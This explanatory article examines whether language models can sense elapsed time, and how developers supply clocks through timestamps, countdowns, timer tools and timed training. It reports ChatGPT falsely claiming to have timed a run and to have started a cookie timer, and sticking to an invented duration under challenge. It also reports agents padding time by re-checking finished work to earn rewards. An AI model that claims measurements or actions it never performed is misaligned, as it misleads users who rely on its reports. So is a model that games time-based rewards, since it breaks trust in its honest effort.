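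A model that said "probably around ten minutes, judging by how much we've written" would be making a reasonable inference and presenting it as one. The problem in the stopwatch example was mostly the model's claim about where the number came from. Someone who forgot to start the timer for a friend's run might guess the time, but they would normally know that they hadn't timed it.

Besides a record of events, a person's guess draws on hunger, stiff legs and fading light, which all depend on how much time has really passed.

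A more radical version of the objection denies that people have privileged access to their own minds. On a view associated with the philosopher Peter Carruthers, we know our own minds by interpreting ourselves the way we interpret other people. Self-knowledge would then ordinarily be inference, and a model that estimated time from its transcript would be doing what we do. Singh and colleagues accept that this kind of introspection is easier to achieve, and they direct their criticism at stronger claims. But ChatGPT did badly even by this standard, because it failed to use Husk's statement, which was in its context, that the run had lasted only seconds.

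The other objection is that models do show some limited introspection, so being wrong about time doesn't prove that they are wrong about their preferences or their uncertainty. This is correct, since preferences and uncertainty, unlike seconds, may be inside the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but is not universal or reliable. Each kind of report therefore needs its own test, and Opus 4.1's 20% success rate on injected concepts is no reason to believe what it says about how long a reply took.

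Time is a useful test case because anyone with a phone can check the answer. Husk could see that ChatGPT had measured nothing, even though it gave fluent, specific answers and stuck to them when repeatedly challenged. People tend to take those same qualities as signs of sincerity when a model describes something they can't check, such as a preference or a feeling, but the qualities are poor evidence of sincerity there too.

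### Could a model feel time passing?

A model's own statements give little help in deciding whether "this has been a long conversation" could ever describe an experience. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) tested a related kind of report by injecting a pattern associated with pain into a model's hidden states. The pattern changed the model's behaviour and remained readable at the point where the answer took shape, and the model could learn to name it without error. Without that training, though, the model reported the pattern at most 2.2 percentage points more often than in matched control trials. The reports didn't reveal even the presence of the pattern, and whether the model felt any pain is a separate question.

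According to *Don't Ask* (2026), asking a model to rate its state numerically also changes that state, so the rating shouldn't count as a measurement unless someone can show that it tracks the state before the question.

A better experiment on felt duration might use the model's internal signal of remaining length, which Merzouk and colleagues were able to raise or lower. Researchers could change that signal without changing the text, then ask the model whether the task seems long. If its answers changed with the signal, "this is taking a while" would at least be based on something inside the model, but that wouldn't show that the model felt anything.

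The best argument against the idea that models feel duration is that timing takes two processes, one to be timed and another to compare it with. A person waiting for a kettle has a heartbeat, wandering attention and growing impatience, which all continue whatever the kettle does. A turn-based model has only one process, writing tokens, so it has nothing to compare that process with. If we slow the hardware tenfold, every hidden state stays the same, and so would any feeling that depended on those states. It is hard to see how this could be a feeling of duration if it would be the same after four seconds as after forty.

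Defenders of the possibility can answer that this argument would also show that people never feel duration. If everything in a person's body and in the room around them slowed down tenfold, they would notice nothing, and the afternoon would feel as long as usual. We would still say that people feel duration, but that the feeling depends on how much happens, and in what order, relative to everything else they can notice. A model also goes through ordered states. Later states draw on earlier ones, and some carry information about how much is left to write. If experience depends on how a system is organised rather than what it is made of, a view that philosophers call functionalism, a long answer might feel long in tokens, with no fixed conversion into seconds.

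The sceptic can fairly reply that a progress bar also carries information about how much is left, and nobody thinks it feels time pass. But that objection is about whether language models feel anything at all. Someone who thinks a model might feel something has no special reason to exclude a feeling of duration. Lindsey explicitly leaves subjective experience aside, and his experiments couldn't settle whether models have it.

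Models that process a continuous stream complicate the first argument, because they keep receiving slices of audio and video during silence and could compare these with their own speech. On the more generous view, a thousand-word answer might feel long to an ordinary chat model, but a user's three-hour absence would feel like nothing, because the model processes no tokens until the user comes back.

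## Giving models a clock

Developers can tell a model what time it is without settling whether it can feel time pass. The ways of doing this differ mainly in how much work they leave to the model. The table applies them to the stained jumper from the first example, which the user put in to soak for half an hour at noon and asked about at three o'clock.

| What the developer supplies | What the model still has to do |
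|---|---|
| The date | Guess, because noon and three o'clock fall on the same day |
| A countdown from 30 minutes | Read that the time is up |
| A note that three hours have passed | Compare three hours with half an hour |
| The time on every message | Subtract noon from three o'clock, then compare |
| A clock tool | Decide to call it, find a reading from noon, subtract, then compare |

### What the software can write in

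Including the date in the instructions takes a handful of tokens. It stops a model from assuming that it is still the year its training data ended, but it can't help with anything shorter than a day. Adding the hour would prevent some of the bedtime advice that Claude gave in the morning, but only if the harness uses the user's local time. When a server reports 15:30 in universal time, it is 8:30 in the morning for a user in California in summer.

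A date at the top of the context is also only correct when the harness writes it. If the user comes back two days later, the harness can leave the old date in place or replace it. Replacing it means reprocessing everything after it, because the stored results of processing a conversation can be reused only up to the first change in the text. Uberti and Malkani (2026), in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, describe the same problem in OpenAI's voice system. Shortening a long conversation changes earlier context, which invalidates the stored results, and rebuilding them adds delay.

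A date at the top of the prompt changes once a day, so it seldom forces the system to reprocess the conversation. If the top also showed the time in minutes, almost every new message in a 50,000-token conversation would force the system to process all 50,000 tokens again. Putting the time next to the newest message avoids this, because everything before it stays the same.

Timestamps on messages avoid it too, as long as the harness writes each one once and never changes it. This works for a fixed time such as "sent at 12:00", but a label such as "sent 3 hours ago" would need constant rewriting. Timestamps do add tokens. If a full date and time takes about 15 tokens, a chat of 40 messages carries 600 extra, which hardly matters. An agent's transcript with 2,000 entries would carry 30,000 extra, and the harness resends them all at every step.

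Timestamps can also distract models. They led most of the models that Cheng and colleagues tested to make more tool calls, including some that people thought unnecessary. And a model that sees a time at the start of each of its earlier replies may begin its next reply with a made-up time in the same format. A harness can guard against this by attaching times only to the user's messages and the tool results, but then the transcript doesn't record when each reply ended.

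If a note states the elapsed time, the model doesn't have to subtract one timestamp from another. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, such notes worked barely better than plain timestamps, because most of the errors came after the subtraction. The developer also has to decide which interval to state. The answer about the jumper depends on the time since the soaking began, and by the tenth message that may be very different from the time since the last message, which is the obvious interval to choose.

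A running budget counter goes further by showing the model how much is left. A countdown helped Sehgal and colleagues' main model close far more deals. However, a countdown works only where there is a limit, and the software can normally update it only between steps, so a model that reasons for ten minutes without a break gets no new figure until it has finished.

The counter also has to measure time. *Timely Machine* describes an earlier system by Liu and colleagues that told an agent how many tool calls it had left. That helps control spending, but ten remaining calls could take ten seconds or ten minutes, depending on the tools.

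Developers who call a model directly can use any of these methods. People who use a chat app get only what the company supplies. *Before You Continue* suggested that this was at most the current date or time in the system prompt. Asking the assistant what it receives is a poor check, because ChatGPT readily and falsely claimed to have a timer. A better check is to ask for the exact time, ask again a few minutes later, and compare both answers with a clock. If the app fails, the user can type the time into the chat when it matters.

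### A clock the model has to ask for

A clock tool uses few tokens when time is irrelevant, and it leaves the earlier text unchanged. But the model has to detect when it needs the time, then stop writing while the harness runs the tool and returns the result.

Many models don't notice how much time has passed, even when they have a timer. *Timely Machine* gave models mathematics and science problems with a time limit and instructions to treat time as their most critical resource. Their only tool was a timer that returned the seconds elapsed. In the strictest version, the limit was three quarters of the time an unhurried attempt had taken. The table shows how often each model used the timer at least once, and how often it finished within the limit.

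| Model | AIME: used timer | On time | GPQA Diamond: used timer | On time | MATH: used timer | On time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 40% | 33% | 8% | 48% | 8% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 33% | 100% | 43% | 100% | 75% |
| Qwen3-8B | 53% | 30% | 94% | 36% | 66% | 48% |
| Qwen3-14B | 10% | 30% | 8% | 18% | 6% | 38% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27% | 33% | 52% | 34% | 26% | 46% |

(AIME is a competition for strong school mathematicians, and MATH is an easier collection of competition problems.)

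DeepSeek-V3.2 checked the timer on every problem but still ran over time on two thirds of the AIME problems. The researchers explain that reasoning models like this one can't control how much they write. GPT-5.1 rarely checked the timer, yet it finished more of the GPQA questions on time than DeepSeek did because it tended to answer after one short burst of reasoning. Checking the timer is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for finishing on time. Some answers were probably on time by luck, since a model's running time varies between attempts.

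The researchers say that the time limit made GPT-5.1 reason extremely briefly, and that its accuracy fell as a result.

The models in this test are about a year old or more. In AgentTime, GPT-6 Astra used an ordinary clock to work for close to the requested time, which suggests that newer models can use the tool much better. But the timer results show that giving a model a clock doesn't guarantee the model will use it well.

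### Training on timed tasks

The rest of *Timely Machine* is about the second job. Its starting point is that an agent's time has two parts:

total time = time spent generating text + time spent waiting for tools

Developers often limit a model's work by capping its tokens, which is reasonable when the model spends almost no time waiting for tools. With slow tools, two runs can use the same number of tokens and differ in length by an hour. The researchers therefore set budgets in seconds and include the time spent waiting.

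A calculation with made-up speeds shows why this should change an agent's behaviour. A small model thinks for 5 seconds per step, a large one thinks for 10, and both have ten minutes.

| Tool delay | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120 steps | 60 steps |
| 50 seconds | 10 steps | 10 steps |

The small model gets twice as many attempts when the tool is instant, but it loses this advantage when the tool is slow. An agent using a slow tool should think harder before each call, because the result then depends on the quality of each step.

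The researchers found this pattern when they had six Qwen3 models play old text adventures such as *Zork*, in which the player types commands and scores points. They controlled the delay of each command. In one game, with no delay and a time budget of 50 to 120 seconds, the model with 8 billion parameters beat those with 14 and 32 billion. With delays of about 50 seconds, the largest model was best in every game. The three smallest models did worse than the larger ones at every delay, so their speed did not make up for their weaker play.

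To teach a model to use a time budget, they started with Qwen3-8B and trained it in two stages. In the first, it imitated about a million worked solutions that a much larger model had written with a timer and various time limits, along with recorded game play and a large set of data-science examples. The second stage was reinforcement learning. The model attempted each task eight times, and training favoured the attempts that earned more reward. The reward depended on both the answer and the clock:

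- a late answer earns 0
- a wrong answer in the right format and on time earns a small fixed reward
- a right answer on time earns the fixed reward, plus a reward for being right, plus a bonus for using the time available

The bonus is a constant multiplied by

U = sin(π/2 × time taken ÷ time limit)

U is 0.38 for a right answer that takes a quarter of the time allowed, 0.71 at half the time, 0.99 at nine tenths and 1 at the limit. The curve is almost flat at the end, so a model gains very little by running close to the deadline and loses everything if it overruns. The researchers chose this shape so that small timing differences near the deadline would not change the reward much.

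It is odd to reward a model for taking longer over a right answer, since most users would prefer the same solution in half the time. The aim was to encourage fuller reasoning when time allows, but the same incentive could also teach a model to fill time, as some agents in AgentTime did when they re-checked finished work or slept. The trained model didn't do this in the one full solution that the paper prints. It had 5.31 seconds to find the height of a cylinder, checked the timer twice, and began writing its final answer after 1.36 seconds.

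(The model then reported a total duration of 1.36 seconds, copied from its last reading. It wrote its summary and answer after that reading, so the true total was longer.)

As described in the previous section, a model trained to judge seconds on one machine would be wrong on a faster one. To address this in training, the researchers imitated faster and slower hardware by multiplying the generation time by a varying factor before reporting it to the model. The model could then get right answers by using the timer, but not by assuming a fixed number of seconds per token.

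The trained model, TimelyLM-8B, used the timer on every problem. This table shows how often the model answered within the strictest time limit after each stage of training.

| Training | AIME | GPQA Diamond | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen3-8B) | 30.0% | 36.0% | 48.0% |
| Imitation | 46.7% | 48.0% | 56.0% |
| Imitation, then ordinary reinforcement learning | 33.3% | 46.0% | 48.0% |
| Imitation, then timed reinforcement learning | 53.3% | 52.0% | 56.0% |

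Most of the improvement came from imitation. The timed reinforcement learning added nothing on MATH and gained two problems on AIME, assuming a set of 30 problems, which fits the percentages. The third row may be the most useful to developers because it shows that reinforcement learning that ignored time erased most of the model's learned ability to finish AIME and MATH problems on time. A model taught to keep time early on could therefore lose the skill in later training.

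TimelyLM-8B's reasoning also grew clearly longer as the time limit increased, while that of the untrained Qwen models grew only slightly. This is better evidence of time management than finishing on time alone, which a model could do by always being brief.

The trained model did not always answer correctly when it finished in time. On MATH, it finished 56% of problems in time and got 52% right, so nearly every answer it gave was correct. On AIME, it finished 53% in time but got 33% right, no more than DeepSeek-V3.2. A clock can get a model to stop, but a hard problem may need more thought than the limit allows.

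The gains on the longer tasks are harder to attribute to timekeeping. TimelyLM-8B averaged 27.5 in *Zork*, against 2.3 for Qwen3-8B, but its training set of 16 games included all four test games. It also beat GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 on all four machine-learning tasks. The researchers attribute this to its code reliably finishing within the time limit, while the larger models sometimes wrote code too elaborate to finish in time. The data-science examples probably helped too. Extra time made little difference on the machine-learning tasks because the first few attempts usually determined the result.

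### Models that receive input at a steady rate

All these remedies give a turn-based model readings from an external clock. A model that processes a continuous stream could also track time from the input itself, because the input arrives on a schedule.

An ordinary chat model can't convert tokens into seconds without knowing its speed. In Thinking Machines' design, every slice of input covers 200 milliseconds, whatever it contains. Counting slices and counting seconds are then the same thing up to a constant:

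elapsed time = number of slices × 0.2 seconds

A run of 7 minutes and 42 seconds, the time that ChatGPT invented for Husk, would fill 2,310 slices, and a run he stopped after five seconds would fill 25. Slower hardware can't stretch the same slices over a longer period, because the sound arrives in real time and a slow system falls behind. The argument that a chat model can't know how long its reply took relied on the text being the same at any speed. That argument doesn't apply here, because a longer wait produces a longer context.

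This depends on the sound arriving regularly. Uberti and Malkani write that OpenAI's live voice system has to deliver every piece of audio on schedule, and that the company switched from measuring capacity in requests to measuring how many conversations it could run with every piece on time. When data arrives late over a poor connection, the software can stretch the sound slightly to cover the gap, then speed it up to catch up. The count may be a little off at any moment, but the errors shouldn't build up.

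Even with a regular pulse, the model has to keep track of the number of slices in some form, and language models count their own text badly. A 5% error on the 2,310 slices would put the run off by 23 seconds. A breathing exercise with a cue every four seconds should be much easier, because the model has to keep track of only 20 slices at a time.

When a call outgrows the context limit, OpenAI's system gives a shortened version of the conversation to a fresh copy of the model, which takes over without an audible interruption. If the shortened version leaves out silent stretches, the slices that recorded them are lost, and the model can't work out the length of the call by counting slices. The software would have to write the elapsed time into the summary, so the model would again depend on a timestamp.

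Thinking Machines built two tests of timing for its model. In TimeSpeak, the model must speak at times the user has set, as in the breathing exercise. In CueSpeak, it must react at the right moment to something it hears, for example by supplying the correct word whenever the user slips into another language, while the user is still talking. Another language model grades the answers and accepts only those with both the right content and the right timing. The Decoder's *Thinking Machines Lab ships its first model* reports the company's claim that no existing model can meaningfully do these tasks or its tests of reacting to video. The company says competitors stayed silent or answered wrongly.

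The company wrote and ran the tests itself, so someone else needs to repeat the comparison. The tests also cover only some of what people mean by keeping time. Reacting to a cue takes quick attention but no measurement of duration, and waiting four seconds takes a little measurement. Saying afterwards how long a mile took requires much more, and neither test measures it, though the company gives it as an example of what turn-based voice systems can't do. A fuller set would have a model stay silent for a given number of seconds before answering, finish a passage within a time limit, leave equal gaps between words, and copy a tempo that the user demonstrates.

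### Has the ChatGPT timer arrived?

Tech Newsday's *OpenAI acknowledges ChatGPT voice model cannot track time* (10 April 2026) reported Sam Altman's estimate that a working timer would take "maybe another year", which would be about the spring of 2027.

The Tom's Guide reporter who tried the old voice mode asked it to start a ten-minute timer for some cookies. It replied that it had started one and would tell her when the time was up. Half an hour later she had heard nothing. The old system had no timer, and even with one it could not have alerted her, because a turn-based voice model speaks only after the user does.

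Three months after Altman's remark, OpenAI replaced that system with voice models that listen and speak at the same time and decide many times a second whether to talk, wait, interrupt or call a tool (*Introducing GPT‑Live*, 8 July 2026). The company says this lets them "maintain a better sense of time".

The new design removes the second obstacle, since GPT-Live can start talking without a prompt. It is less clear whether the design removes the first. The announcement mentions no timer and gives no results for timing. It compares GPT-Live with the old voice mode on interruptions, conversational flow and scientific reasoning, among other things. Nobody seems to have published an independent test, so there is no good evidence yet on whether the timer Altman described exists. Anyone with the app could learn a lot by repeating the cookie test at one, five and ten minutes.

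A developer needn't wait for the model to learn to track time. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (September 2026) says that the voice model can hand actions to the tools a developer pairs it with. If one of those tools were a ten-minute timer, the model would only have to recognise the request and start the timer, and ordinary software would do the counting.

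### Time kept by the application

The application can also keep time itself and call the model only when a task is due. ChatGPT's scheduled tasks work this way, with the software storing the instruction and the time it should run.

Since August, people on the free plan have been able to have three such tasks active, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026). Each task can run once or repeat at most once a day, within a flexible window. This suits a morning news summary, but not a timer for baking cookies.

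The same update lets Plus and Pro subscribers have a task start when something happens, such as an email arriving or a colleague posting in a Slack channel, instead of at a set time. If a supplier's email starts the task, an agent waiting for a delivery doesn't have to judge how long to wait before checking again. The vending agents misjudged this. The agent still needs a timer as a fallback in case the email never comes.

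Break reminders, which OpenAI added to long ChatGPT sessions in August 2025, are simpler still. The application records when a session began and shows a message after a certain amount of time, so the language model need not be involved. Claude's advice to go to bed came from the model, so it appeared when the conversation resembled a late-night one rather than after a measured amount of time.

That reliability matters when the law sets the interval. California's Senate Bill 243, signed in October 2025, covers companion chatbots, which are built for ongoing social conversation. An operator that knows a user is a minor must remind them, at least every three hours of continuing use, that they should take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. A company that put this rule in the model's instructions but didn't give it a clock would be relying on the model's estimate of when three hours had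 passed.

Even with an exact timer, the operator has to decide what counts as a continuing conversation. A teenager might chat for two hours, go to lunch for 50 minutes and then chat for two more. An application that restarts its count after every long pause would never show a three-hour reminder, while one that adds up the time spent chatting would show it an hour after lunch.
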